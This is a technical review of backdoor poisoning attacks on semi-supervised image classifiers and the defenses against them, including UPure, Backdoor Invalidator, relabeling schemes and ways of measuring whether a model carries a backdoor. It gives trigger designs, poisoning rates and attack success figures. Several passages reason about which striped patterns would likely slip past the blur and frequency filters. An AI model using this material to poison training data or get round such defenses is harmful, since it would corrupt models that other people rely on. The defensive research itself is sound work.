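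Shejwalkar and colleagues reran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images and found the gap already described for FixMatch in all five algorithms. Attack success ranged from 10.9% to 35.8% when the attacker had the victim's labeled images, and from 0.9% to 1.2% when the attacker had the same number of randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. They argue that the perturbations are fragile, so the images no longer get the target label after random distortions.

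This explains the failure only in part, since the distortions were the same in both versions but the attacker's labeled data changed. A model trained on the victim's own labeled images probably makes many of the victim model's early mistakes, and a perturbation tuned to those mistakes has a better chance of working. In the MixMatch test, success fell from 22.0% to 1.0% even though each side had 4,000 images, so the attacker in the second version is unlikely to have failed because it had too few images to train a useful model.

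The two groups also seem to have attacked different training procedures. According to Feng and Li, DeHiB assumes that the victim first trains a model on the labeled images and then continues training on the unlabeled ones. An attacker who has the labeled images could build a close copy of that intermediate model and design the perturbations for it. FixMatch normally trains on both sets from the start, so the attacker has no fixed intermediate model to copy.

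Feng and Li say that DeNeB, a related attack, is much stronger than DeHiB when the victim starts from a pretrained model. When they tested DeNeB on models trained from scratch, its success rate was only 8.5% to 9.3%, and the poisoned images gradually moved into their true classes during training. The success rate rose to between 18.9% and 30.1% when they used only target-class images.

Shejwalkar and colleagues say the original attack also used 20 times as much poisoned data as theirs. They report that it achieved almost nothing in their tests even when they poisoned 10% of the data, but they don't say whether the attacker in that test had the victim's labels. A fair test of the original claim would use the victim's labels, the original amount of poisoning, and a model first trained on the labeled images.

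DeHiB's reported success and its later failure are therefore compatible. The attack looks weak against a trainer who has a private labeled set and trains from scratch, but a trainer who uses a public labeled set, or starts from a model trained on one, gives the attacker much of what DeHiB needs.

### What a trainer can expect from different augmentations

Feng and Li tested their patch and their optimized pattern on six algorithms that distort images in different ways. One was virtual adversarial training (VAT), which finds the small change to each image that most alters the model's prediction, then trains the model to keep its prediction the same despite that change. The four methods grouped below are simpler or older, and include plain pseudo-labeling.

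| Method | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Optimized pattern, CIFAR-10 | Patch, SVHN | Optimized pattern, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 22.3% | 97.1% | 67.2% | 79.6% |
| VAT | 59.3% | 87.1% | 8.0% | 28.7% |
| Four other methods | 30.1% to 60.4% | 88.7% to 94.5% | 8.3% to 10.3% | 45.3% to 75.8% |

On CIFAR-10, FixMatch was the least vulnerable to the patch and the most vulnerable to the optimized pattern. VAT was the least vulnerable to the optimized pattern. Feng and Li attribute this to the fact that the pattern resembles the changes VAT trains against, which suggests that an augmentation protects best against triggers that resemble it. But VAT's advantage on CIFAR-10 was small, and its accuracy without an attack was 87.3%, compared with 93.6% for FixMatch.

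This rule may not be reliable, because on SVHN the patch worked only against FixMatch, the method with Cutout. Feng and Li used a different network and fewer labels for SVHN, and they do not explain the reversal. FixMatch was also the most accurate method on SVHN, so it may have labeled more of the poisoned images correctly.

A trainer has more room to change the augmentations in the strong view, since the weak view has to stay recognizable enough to produce good labels. The strong view is also the better place to remove a trigger, because the model learns the trigger directly only from that view.

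Larger or more frequent masks should help against a small patch, but they are unlikely to stop a grid, because a mask that hid most of the grid would also hide most of the airplane. Blurring or resizing the strong view might weaken a fine pattern more than it harms large shapes such as wings, though a coarser pattern would probably survive. I found no experiment that tests blurring or resizing against a backdoor in semi-supervised training.

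A distortion can also help against the backdoor without erasing the trigger. In the worked example, the strong view halves the content but leaves the trigger intact. If it halved both, the easy image's first push on the trigger would fall from 0.148 to 0.074. The trigger would lose its advantage over the real content, but its weight would keep growing, though more slowly, because the trigger would still help the model match the label.

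The attacker can also plan around the trainer's augmentations, because the defaults are public. Shejwalkar and colleagues designed their grid to survive them. Using an unusual augmentation and keeping it private would make this planning harder, although a pattern as simple as a grid may survive many distortions its designer never considered.

Before a long training run, a trainer can at least add a few different patterns to some images, generate the strong views and see which patterns remain. The model will have little chance to learn a pattern that nearly always disappears. If one remains visible, the trainer can't rely on the augmentations to stop it and will need another defense, such as filtering the images before training.

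## Testing for a backdoor and removing it

A trainer who doesn't know which unlabeled images carry a trigger can apply a filter to all of them. The filter alters each image slightly and is meant to ruin the trigger while leaving the airplane recognizable. Two defenses from 2025 do this, and both target fine, repeating patterns like the grid.

### Altering the fine detail of every image

Lee and colleagues call their defense UPure, short for Unlabeled Data Purification. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat tone to waves that alternate at almost every pixel. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 of these patterns in each color channel, and each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. UPure treats every unlabeled image as follows:

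1. It computes the coefficients and arranges them in a square, with the coarsest pattern at the top left and the finest at the bottom right.
2. It alters the 16-by-16 block at the bottom right, which holds a quarter of the coefficients.
3. It converts the coefficients back into an image, applies Cutout, and returns the image to the unlabeled set.

The table gives results for three ways of altering the block, with FixMatch on CIFAR-10 and the grid on 0.2% of the images.

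| Change to the block | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 97.54% | 92.80% |
| Set the coefficients to zero | 0.72% | 90.52% |
| Replace them with those of a labeled image | 0.00% | 88.86% |
| Add random noise | 0.00% | 91.05% |

Lee and colleagues chose the noise, which reduces accuracy the least. It works surprisingly well for such a faint change. Judging by the peak signal-to-noise ratio they report (45.43 decibels, a measure of image quality), the noise typically changes a color value by about 1.4 steps out of 255, while the grid in their sample pictures has a strength of 30. Their theoretical argument doesn't fully explain why such faint noise works, because they count how many coefficients change, not by how much. The noise version would be worth replicating independently before anyone relies on it.

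The reported fall in attack success from 99.78% to 0% comes from FlexMatch on STL-10, where clean accuracy rose slightly, from 90.46% to 90.95%. UPure did worst with ReMixMatch on CIFAR-10, where attack success fell only from 83.65% to 29.62%. When Lee and colleagues trained ReMixMatch with UPure on clean data, the model assigned 1.85% of triggered test images to the target class, so most of the remaining 29.62% must come from the backdoor. They suspect that distribution alignment interferes with the defense. With UPure, ReMixMatch also lost about 9 points of clean accuracy on STL-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100.

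Many trainers will apply a filter to data that nobody has poisoned, so its effect on accuracy in that case matters too. With UPure applied to clean CIFAR-10, FixMatch reached 87.96% accuracy and ReMixMatch 77.82%. The nearest comparison is with the undefended models trained on poisoned data, which reached 92.80% and 87.86%. If those figures are a fair guide, UPure lowers accuracy by about 5 to 10 points when the data is clean.

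Block size also matters. Small blocks left some of the backdoor in place, while a 24-by-24 block removed it but lowered accuracy by 2.33 points. With the standard block, attack success stayed near zero at every poisoning rate tested, from 0.15% to 0.5%. UPure also cut the success rate of Freq, the faint trigger from self-supervised learning, from 91.20% to zero.

### Blurring, complementary labels and mix-up

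Wang and colleagues combine three measures in a defense called Backdoor Invalidator. The first is a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel at distance $d$ gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{-d^2/(2\gamma^2)}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the amount of blur and equals 1 in the main experiments. With this setting, stripes one pixel wide keep only about 1.4% of their contrast, so a pattern of strength 20 shrinks to about 0.3. An airplane's wing is much wider and mostly survives.

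On CIFAR-10 with FixMatch, the filter alone cut the grid's success rate from 93.8% to 8.9% and clean accuracy from 94.2% to 92.6%. Lee and colleagues' Gaussian filter also stopped the attack in their test, but clean accuracy fell by 28 points. They blurred only the unlabeled images, whereas Wang and colleagues also blur the labeled ones. This difference may explain the loss, because a model that learns mostly from blurred images may do badly on sharp ones, but a stronger blur could also explain it. On SVHN, whose large digits are easier to recognize when blurred than CIFAR-10 images are, Lee and colleagues' filter lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points.

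Both groups blur the picture before making the weak and strong views. Neither tested blurring only the strong view, which would leave the weak view sharp enough to produce good labels.

The second measure is the complementary learning described earlier. For each unlabeled image, the program marks class $j$ as wrong with probability

$$(1 - p_j)\,\sigma_t$$

Here $p_j$ is the model's probability for class $j$, and $\sigma_t$ is the share of unlabeled images on which the weak-view and strong-view predictions currently agree. If $\sigma_t$ is 0.5 and the model gives an image 0.91 for airplane and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes, the program marks each of the nine as wrong with a probability of about 0.5, and airplane with a probability of 0.045. On average the image gets between four and five negative labels, which reveal much less about the target class than a hard pseudo-label would.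 The program assigns more negative labels as the predictions agree more often.

Complementary learning is used only in the first stage of training. The second stage introduces the third measure, trigger mix-up, which is the blending with clean labeled images described earlier. It also brings back FixMatch's ordinary consistency loss, with a weight that grows over time. Wang and colleagues expect the model to have learned the real features of each class by then, so the trigger should contribute less.

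The table gives the grid's success against FixMatch for different combinations, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

| Measures used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% (94.2%) | 91.8% (71.1%) |
| Filter | 8.9% (92.6%) | 11.2% (59.4%) |
| Filter and complementary learning | 0.4% (84.1%) | 0.3% (51.3%) |
| Filter and mix-up | 5.7% (93.1%) | 12.4% (65.9%) |
| All three | 2.5% (93.4%) | 3.2% (65.4%) |

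Complementary learning gives the strongest protection but reduces accuracy the most, and adding mix-up restores most of the lost accuracy. The full combination reduces accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10 but by almost six points on CIFAR-100.

Those CIFAR-10 models had 4,000 labels, far more than many users of semi-supervised learning have. Backdoor Invalidator reached 86.4% clean accuracy with 250 labels and 78.1% with 40. Sohn and colleagues got about 95% from ordinary FixMatch with 250 labels. The training setups differ, but a trainer with few labels should expect this defense to reduce clean accuracy substantially.

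The defense also weakens when the attacker poisons much of the target class. Attack success was still only 7.6% with the grid on half of the target-class images in CIFAR-10, but it reached 21.3% with the grid on every target-class image in CIFAR-100.

### Triggers that the filters have not faced

Wang and colleagues report an average fall in attack success from 84.7% to 1.8%. They tested five triggers, but three of them (the white squares, Narcissus and DeHiB) did little against the undefended models. The average seems to cover only the other two, grid and Freq, since their results for FixMatch and FlexMatch alone average 84.3% before the defense and 1.6% after it. Both of these triggers consist of fine detail, and Lee and colleagues used the same two against UPure.

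Neither group reports a test in which the attacker knew the defense and designed a trigger to get past it. This is a serious gap because, judging by the arithmetic, the filters look weak against some striped patterns. Smooth stripes that repeat every eight pixels keep about 73% of their contrast after the Gaussian filter. They also lie outside UPure's block, which contains only waves that repeat about every four pixels or less in both directions. Plain vertical stripes lie outside the block however narrow they are, because they don't vary from top to bottom. None of these studies showed that such stripes would make a good trigger, so they would have to be tested to find out whether the defenses fail.

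Other triggers have succeeded, such as Connor and Emanuele's large patch and Feng and Li's optimized patterns. A filter for fine detail would leave much of a large patch intact. Backdoor Invalidator may still help here, because complementary learning and mix-up act on the link between trigger and class, whatever the trigger looks like. UPure has no comparable second defense.

### Finding poisoned images by their resemblance

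Carlini proposed two defenses against his own attack, in which a chain of blended images carries a wrong label from one picture to another. Both flag a small number of suspicious images for removal or human review.

One defense compares the images. Blends of two pictures in different proportions lie on a straight line if we treat each image as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values. Carlini could find three images on such a line in under ten minutes on one graphics processor. He also used clustering, which starts with every image in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The blends ended up in the largest group, and removing it stopped the attack. He warns that an attacker could avoid detection by shifting or recoloring the blends.

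The comparison does not carry over to triggers. For two photographs $x$ and $x'$ with the same trigger $T$,

$$(x + T) - (x' + T) = x - x'$$

Apart from rounding and clipping, the trigger cancels out when two poisoned images are compared. Two poisoned airplanes are therefore as far apart as they were before the attack, and the trigger gives clustering by pixel distance no basis for grouping them. Comparing only the fine detail of each image might work better against a grid, because it would remove most of the airplane, but it would again protect only against fine patterns.

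### Watching predictions change together

Carlini's other defense uses the history of training. After every epoch, the program saves the model's prediction for each unlabeled image. Let $\Delta_k(u)$ be the change in the prediction for image $u$ between epochs $k$ and $k+1$. If $u$ influences $v$, then $v$ should change in a similar way one epoch later. Carlini measures this, in essence, with

$$I(u, v) = \sum_k \big\lVert \Delta_k(u) - \Delta_{k+1}(v) \big\rVert^2$$

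and adds a similar term for the final predictions. A low score means that $v$ closely follows $u$. For each image he averages the five lowest scores, on the theory that many different images influence a clean image a little, while a few others control an image in his chain.

The scores clearly separated poisoned images from clean ones. In one FixMatch run on CIFAR-10, with 0.2% of the images poisoned, clean images had an average score of about 0.02, and every poisoned image scored below 0.0002. The method still found all the poisoned images when the attack had failed, though it then also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, or about 50 in a set of 50,000. The clean images closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, which a trainer can remove with little harm. The main drawback is that the trainer has to train twice, once to collect the history and once without the suspicious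 images.

Carlini's score may not work as well on triggers, even though Connor and Emanuele saw poisoned images change class together. The score is based on a delay of one epoch, which suits a label moving along a chain better than a trigger that changes many images at once.

Consider two images in a two-class problem whose probability for airplane rises from 0.1 to 0.9:

| How the predictions change | Score |
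|---|---|
| Both jump in one epoch, the second image one epoch after the first | 0 |
| Both jump in the same epoch | 2.56 |
| Both jump, several epochs apart | 2.56 |
| Both rise evenly over the same eight epochs | 0.04 |
| Both rise evenly over eight epochs, at different times | 0.32 |

The score separates images that move together from unconnected images when the change is gradual, but not when it is abrupt. A trainer looking for triggers should therefore also compare changes within the same epoch, which requires only a small adjustment to the formula.

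A second difficulty is that the model's predictions on clean images also change together. When the model learns to recognize airplanes, many clear photographs of airplanes will pass the confidence threshold at about the same time, along with the clearest poisoned ones. The method seems more likely to catch the ambiguous images whose predictions change later because of the trigger. Carlini tested the method only on his own attack and expects future attacks to get around it.

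### A mass change as a warning sign

A simpler check would be to count how many images enter each class after every epoch and investigate any sudden surge. The jump Connor and Emanuele observed makes this reasonable, but they knew which images they had poisoned and could plot those separately, while the trainer sees only the total. If 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 all switched to airplane at once, the class would grow by 2%, and ordinary training or FlexMatch's moving thresholds might produce changes of that size. The trainer would need to know how often surges occur in runs on clean data before treating one as a sign of poisoning.

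After a surge, the trainer could still examine the images that switched, for example by averaging them pixel by pixel. Brightness at a given position varies by roughly 60 steps from one CIFAR-10 photograph to another, so averaging 100 photographs reduces that variation to about 6. A shared grid of strength 20 would stay at 20 and should show clearly. If only half of the group carried the grid, it would appear at strength 10, still above 6. This should work for any fixed pattern, coarse or fine, but not for a pattern that differs from image to image. Nobody has validated this proposal as a detector.

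### Why the loss does not reveal poisoned images

Anti-Backdoor Learning was developed for supervised models and works during training. It picks out the examples whose loss falls fastest, on the assumption that a trigger is easier to learn than real content. It then trains the model to do worse on those examples, which should break the link between the trigger and the class.

When Shejwalkar and colleagues used this defense with FixMatch on CIFAR-10, attack success was 89.3%, compared with 88.1% without it. Wang and colleagues also found almost no effect, with attack success falling from 93.8% to 92.6%. Poisoned and clean images have nearly the same loss, probably because of strong augmentation, so the defense's first step fails to identify which images to unlearn.

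Pseudo-labels probably make the problem worse. FixMatch doesn't train on a poisoned image until the model is already confident about it, so the early, rapid fall in loss that the method is designed to detect cannot occur.

### Measuring attack success in a finished model

If the trainer has a suspected trigger, testing for it is straightforward. Suppose that the suspected target class in a CIFAR-10 model is airplane:

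1. Remove the 1,000 airplanes from the test set, which leaves 9,000 images.
2. Run the model on these images unchanged and count how many it classifies as airplanes.
3. Add the trigger to each image, keep all color values between 0 and 255, and count again.
4. If possible, repeat both counts with a model trained without the suspicious data.

The trigger has to go onto the original image, before the program rescales the colors for the network. Otherwise its strength will be wrong. The counts might look like this, where 7,929 corresponds to the 88.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured and the other numbers are made up for illustration:

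| Model | Called airplane without trigger | Called airplane with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 72 of 9,000 (0.8%) | 7,929 of 9,000 (88.1%) |
| Comparison model | 81 of 9,000 (0.9%) | 135 of 9,000 (1.5%) |

The trigger raises the rate of "airplane" answers by 87.3 points in the suspect model and by 0.6 points in the comparison model. The 0.6-point rise is the ordinary confusion the pattern causes in a model that never trained on it. Without the first column, a trainer could conclude that a model has a backdoor when it just predicts "airplane" too often.

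The trainer can find the target class by running all 10,000 test images with and without the trigger and counting the predictions for each class. A strong backdoor would raise one class's count from about 1,000 to several thousand.

A trigger can cause errors without producing the target class. The attack success rate doesn't count those errors, so accuracy on triggered images is worth measuring separately. Lee and colleagues found that a UDA model trained with UPure was 93.59% accurate on clean images but only 77.47% accurate when they added the trigger.

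### Why clean accuracy gives no warning

A test on ordinary images cannot replace this procedure. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the poisoned FixMatch model was more accurate on ordinary images than the unpoisoned one, at 93.5% compared with 91.1%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that overall accuracy rose by 2.4 points because the trigger helps the model learn the target class, but ordinary variation between training runs seems more likely. In their results, accuracy on the target class rose only from 97.5% to 97.6%, which adds 0.01 points to the total because that class is a tenth of the test set. Nearly all of the gain came from the other nine classes, to which no poisoned image belonged.

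Clean accuracy stays high because clean images don't contain the trigger, so in the worked example its weight has no effect on their predictions.

### Repairing the model

The same property makes repair difficult. The obvious repair is fine-tuning, which continues training on clean labeled images, but those images don't directly change the trigger's weight. The model has also already learned them, so the updates will be small unless the trainer raises the learning rate, which can make the model worse at recognizing real airplanes.

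Fine-pruning removes units in the last convolutional layer that stay inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the rest of the model. This relies on the backdoor using units that clean images don't activate. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original so that its internal activity matches the copy's.

Three groups tried these repairs on FixMatch models trained on CIFAR-10 with the grid. The table gives attack success, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

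| Repair | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% (93.5%) | 93.8% (94.2%) | 97.5% (92.8%) |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5% (92.9%) | 86.5% (90.7%) | 3.6% (92.4%) |
| Fine-pruning | 82.6% (91.7%) | 80.6% (91.5%) | 95.0% (92.7%) |
| Attention distillation | 64.0% (88.4%) | 59.8% (86.5%) | 3.3% (92.3%) |

All three groups found that pruning fails. On SVHN, Shejwalkar and colleagues removed 80% of the units and the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time, so the backdoor evidently shares units with ordinary features.

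Fine-tuning barely helped in two of the studies, but in the third it nearly eliminated the backdoor without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues say they used 5% of the labeled data as extra clean data. This could mean 5% of the 100 labels that FixMatch had, which would be only five images, a surprisingly small number, or 5% of the whole training set, which would be 2,500. But Wang and colleagues had 4,000 labeled images and still measured 86.5%, so the amount of clean data cannot explain the difference by itself. The learning rate might, since Shejwalkar and colleagues found that settings which weakened the backdoor more also reduced accuracy more.

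Attention distillation needs fine-tuning to produce a good copy, so it works only when fine-tuning does. On SVHN, where fine-tuning produced poor copies, Shejwalkar and colleagues lowered attack success only from 97.1% to 92.1%, and clean accuracy fell by 12 points. Wang and colleagues report the same SVHN numbers, but they reuse earlier results, so their figures don't independently confirm the finding.

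Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but the trainer has to measure attack success again afterward, which requires knowing the trigger. Otherwise, the trainer can't tell whether fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 81.5% or 3.6%. A trainer who knows the trigger can repair the model more directly by finding the images that contain it, deleting them and training again from scratch.

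### Checking inputs as they arrive

STRIP tries to detect triggered images when someone submits them, without changing the model. It alters each input heavily, for example by blending it with other photographs, and checks whether the prediction changes. The prediction should vary for an ordinary image but remain the target class for an image whose trigger controls the model.

STRIP caught more than 90% of the triggered inputs when FixMatch was trained on SVHN, but failed completely when it was trained on CIFAR-10. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that STRIP works only when the backdoor is very strong. The attack success rate was 97.1% in the SVHN model and 88.1% in the CIFAR-10 model.

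The worked example shows why a modest difference in attack success could matter so much. A clear ship has content −6, so the model classifies it as an airplane once the trigger's weight exceeds 6. If STRIP blends this picture equally with another clear ship that has no trigger, the content is still −6, but the trigger counts for only half, so its weight must exceed 12 to keep the prediction at airplane. A backdoor with a weight of 8 would therefore change the prediction for the original picture but not for the blend. STRIP would then let the picture through, because the model's predictions for its blends would vary as they do for a clean picture.

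### Searching for an unknown trigger

Most trainers will have no suspected trigger to test, but they can start with a list of patterns that have worked before. A grid like Shejwalkar's has three main settings: the strength of its bright pixels, their width and the gap between them. Ten strengths, four widths and four gaps give 160 grids. Testing each on 10,000 images takes 1.6 million predictions, which is less than 1% of the number of image views that a 200,000-step FixMatch run processes. Testing large patches in various positions as well would still take little compute. A negative result applies only to the patterns on the list and perhaps to similar ones. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values that an attacker can change, so no list can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

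Alternatively, the trainer could use an optimizer to look for the trigger. For each class, it would search for one faint pattern that makes the model assign as many clean images as possible to that class. If one class needed a much weaker pattern than the other nine, the trainer would have reason to suspect that class. But some patterns mislead clean models too, so the search, like the measurement, would need a comparison model. The optimizer may also find a pattern that works without resembling the real trigger.

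The closest evidence comes from a repair method called I-BAU, which searches for a pattern that makes the model err on many clean images and then trains the model to resist it. Lee and colleagues found that I-BAU cut the attack success rate of the Freq trigger from 91.20% to 1.23% but left that of the grid trigger almost unchanged, at 97.50% compared with 97.54% before. The search evidently led to something useful against Freq but missed the grid trigger.

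Other signs that reveal backdoors in supervised models may also be missing. Wang and colleagues say that in attacked semi-supervised models, poisoned images do not form their own cluster in the network's internal activity, and the target class does not stand out by an unusually large score. They give no data for this, so it is best treated as a caution. A trainer can still test for these signs and check any suspicious pattern on the 9,000 images as above, but finding none does not rule out a backdoor.

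## When semi-supervised training weakens a backdoor instead

Pseudo-labels can weaken a backdoor that relies on false labels, although they can install one when the poisoned images really belong to the target class. Suppose a trainer downloads 50,000 labeled images, including ships and dogs that carry a trigger and the label "airplane". If the trainer deletes those labels and a semi-supervised model assigns new ones from the content, the model labels the ships "ship" and the dogs "dog". The trigger then stops predicting "airplane", for the same reason that dirty-label attacks fail against FixMatch.

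Several defenses from 2022 to 2024 use this idea. The trainer doesn't know which labels are false, so each defense first splits the dataset into trusted images, which keep their labels, and suspect images, which lose them.

### The same trigger on two sets of images

Suppose we compare two sets of 100 images that all carry the same trigger, and the trigger does not yet affect the model's predictions. One set has ten images from each CIFAR-10 class, and the other has only airplanes. On the strongly augmented view of each image, the model gives a probability of 0.82 to the true class and 0.02 to each of the other nine.

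As in the worked example, an image's push on the link between the trigger and "airplane" is the probability the label assigns to airplane minus the probability the model assigns to it. An airplane labeled "airplane" pushes the link up by 0.18. A ship labeled "ship" pushes it down by 0.02, but a ship labeled "airplane" pushes it up by 0.98.

| Images with the trigger | Total push if all are labeled "airplane" | Total push if content determines the labels |
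|---|---|---|
| 10 from each of ten classes | 90 | 0 |
| 100 airplanes | 18 | 18 |

In the mixed set, the upward and downward pushes cancel when the pseudo-labels are correct, because 10 × 0.18 equals 90 × 0.02. Deleting the airplanes' labels changes nothing, because the model infers the same label from their content.

### One defense step by step

In *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train two networks on the same poisoned dataset. They let the first, the Victim, learn the backdoor so that it can identify poisoned images. The second, the Beneficiary, is the model they want to use. On CIFAR-10, the procedure runs as follows.

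1. The Victim trains on the whole dataset for one epoch, with the original labels. Triggers are easy to learn, so it soon becomes confident about poisoned images while it is still unsure about most clean ones.
2. The program measures this uncertainty by the entropy of each prediction, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. Images below a threshold become suspects. The threshold falls to 0.2 over three epochs, and after the first epoch the Victim trains only on suspects.
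3. The Beneficiary trains on the trusted images for 100 epochs. The program blends the most influential region of each image with the same region of another image and mixes their labels. In a poisoned image that the Victim missed, this region probably contains the trigger.
4. For another 100 epochs, the Beneficiary also trains on the suspects, without their original labels. The program averages the Beneficiary's predictions over several altered copies of each suspect and takes the most probable class as a hard pseudo-label.
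5. The program weakens any label that the Victim also predicts, for trusted images as well as suspects.

The second step separates images by the entropy of the Victim's predictions. If the Victim gives one class a probability of 0.991 and each of the other nine 0.001, the entropy is 0.07. If it gives one class 0.5 and divides the rest evenly, the entropy is 1.79. Dividing by the maximum entropy, $\ln 10 = 2.30$, gives 0.03 and 0.78, so only the first image is a suspect.

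The last step subtracts the Victim's probabilities $p_V$ from the label $\hat{y}$ and limits the result to between 0 and 1:

$$y' = \text{clip}(\hat{y} - p_V,\, 0,\, 1)$$

Suppose an image of a ship with the trigger still gets the pseudo-label "airplane", and the Victim gives airplane a probability of 0.95. The label's value drops from 1 to 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so the image has only a twentieth of its usual influence. For a clean image of a dog, the Victim might give "dog" a probability of only 0.1, which leaves a label value of 0.9.

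With 10% of the images poisoned, this procedure cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.62% when the trigger was a small square in one corner. For WaNet, which slightly warps the image instead of adding a pattern, the rate fell from 95.84% to 0.54%. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in both cases.

Zhu and colleagues also added the steps one at a time, which shows how much the relabeling contributes:

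| Steps used | Small square | WaNet | Trigger that varies by image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 95.84% | 95.18% |
| Train on trusted images only | 10.01% | 90.97% | 93.04% |
| Add blending | 0.42% | 25.16% | 50.01% |
| Add ordinary semi-supervised training | 1.21% | 1.23% | 28.79% |
| Add label weakening for suspects and trusted images | 0.62% | 0.54% | 1.13% |

Relabeling helped against the second and third attacks, but blending had already stopped the first. The size of relabeling's contribution is uncertain because elsewhere in the paper Zhu and colleagues report attack success before the semi-supervised stage as 75.33% for WaNet and 76.34% for the varying trigger. In both sets of figures, attack success falls greatly by the end of the full procedure.

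### Three other ways to choose the trusted images

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) first train a network without labels, using self-supervised learning to make it represent two altered copies of an image alike. They then freeze all but the final layer, which they train on the labels. A ship image containing the trigger should still resemble other ships to this network, so the false label "airplane" produces a high loss. The half of the dataset with the lowest loss keeps its labels, and MixMatch trains on the rest without them. They repeat this sorting after every epoch.

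*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) starts with ten clean labeled images per class and gradually adds images with low loss. This leaves out many difficult clean images, so the method later trains a copy of the model on all the original labels for one epoch. The copy learns the trigger quickly but makes less progress on difficult clean images, so the half of the dataset whose loss falls least becomes the trusted set.

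*DLP* (Ying and Wu, 2024; journal version 2023) trains a model on all the labels for ten epochs, then ranks the images by the entropy of the model's predictions. It raises the model's loss on the 1% of images predicted most confidently, to make the model unlearn the trigger. FixMatch then trains the model on the 1% predicted least confidently, with their labels, and on all the other images without labels.

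The table compares the four defenses on CIFAR-10. Each result gives attack success before and after the defense, with clean accuracy before and after in parentheses. The clean-label attack slightly changes the pixels of target-class images to make them harder to recognize, then adds a small patch.

| Defense | Poisoning rate | Small square, false labels | Altered images with a patch, true labels |
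|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 5%; 2.5% for clean-label | 100% to 0.96% (94.9% to 92.4%) | 99.3% to 0.01% (94.9% to 89.7%) |
| Gao and colleagues | 5%; 2.5% for clean-label | 100% to 1.2% (94.9% to 93.4%) | 99.9% to 0.9% (94.4% to 93.1%) |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10% | 100% to 0.62% (94.4% to 94.0%) | 96.9% to 1.01% (95.0% to 94.2%) |
| Ying and Wu | 10% | 100% to 0.24% (91.3% to 93.1%) | 99.5% to 0.21% (87.3% to 92.0%) |

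The stated 10% poisoning rate is ambiguous for clean-label attacks. If it is a share of all CIFAR-10 training images, the attacker would have to poison every image in the target class. Zhu and colleagues may mean 10% of the target class, since they also give a clean-label rate of 50% for a dataset with 12 classes.

These defenses reduce accuracy little on clean data. Gao and colleagues measured 93.8% on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and Ying and Wu measured 93.0%, compared with 93.3% for their ordinary training. Computing time varies much more. In Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues' method took almost 13 hours, while their own took less than three.

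### Why the clean-label results are less reassuring than they look

The last column of the table seems to contradict the example of the 100 airplanes, where deleting the labels did nothing. The likely reason is that the pixel changes spoil the pseudo-labels, as Connor and Emanuele's strongest alterations did. Huang and colleagues similarly explain that the altered images look to a network like images from various classes.

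A clean-label attack with recognizable images is a harder test. Zhu and colleagues and Ying and Wu tried one that adds a faint wave to the whole image and changes nothing else. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 64.79% to 0.17% in the first study and from 99.88% to 0% in the second. But Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a wave pattern failed in semi-supervised training even without a defense. None of the four groups reports testing the faint grid, which succeeds in semi-supervised training without a defense.

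These tests also used much higher poisoning rates than the grid needs. The lowest clean-label rate was 0.6%, or 300 CIFAR-10 images, whereas the grid can work with 100. If a network has to learn the trigger from the poisoned images in order to detect them, 100 may be much harder to detect than several thousand.

Zhu and colleagues' label weakening could still help against a grid, because it weakens correct labels too. If the Victim is 95% confident that a triggered airplane is an airplane, the correct label also shrinks to 0.05. For the 100 airplanes in the example, the total push would fall from 18 to 0.9. This depends on the Victim learning the trigger while it is still unsure about ordinary airplanes.

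Huang and colleagues' method has no such step, and it did badly in some of Zhu and colleagues' clean-label tests. After the defense, the attack still succeeded 91.08% of the time when pixel changes were at most 16 out of 255, but 14.88% of the time when they were at most 32. This fits the explanation above, since larger changes should spoil more of the pseudo-labels. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the wave still succeeded 98.47% of the time.

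Yet Huang and colleagues measured 0.01% with changes of the same 16 steps. The target class may account for some of the difference. Their target was cat, which is hard for models to recognize, so few cat images, poisoned or clean, may have had a low enough loss to enter the trusted half. Only 13 of the 1,250 poisoned cat images did. Zhu and colleagues used airplane, an easier class, so more poisoned images could have kept their labels. Testing both classes at the same poisoning rate would check this.

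### Poisoned images among the trusted ones

A poisoned image that the filter misses keeps its false label and teaches the model the trigger from the start. Suppose five of the 90 non-airplanes in the mixed set stay in the trusted part, labeled "airplane". They strengthen the link by 4.9, and the other 95 images add 0.1. The total of 5 is more than a quarter of what 100 clean-label airplanes add.

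Gao and colleagues tested this by poisoning some of their 100 starting images. With one to three poisoned images, all four attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. With four, the success rate jumped to 99.9% for an attack that blends a cartoon into the image and 98.9% for the clean-label attack. It was only 1.3% for the small square and 5.4% for WaNet. They report one result for each number of poisoned images, so four is not a reliable tipping point.

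The size of the trusted set also matters. Huang and colleagues found between 6 and 38 poisoned images in their trusted half, depending on the attack, and the defense still worked. But that half held 25,000 images, so even with 38 poisoned, one would appear only about once every ten batches of 64. If 4 images in a trusted set of 100 were poisoned, each batch would contain two or three on average.

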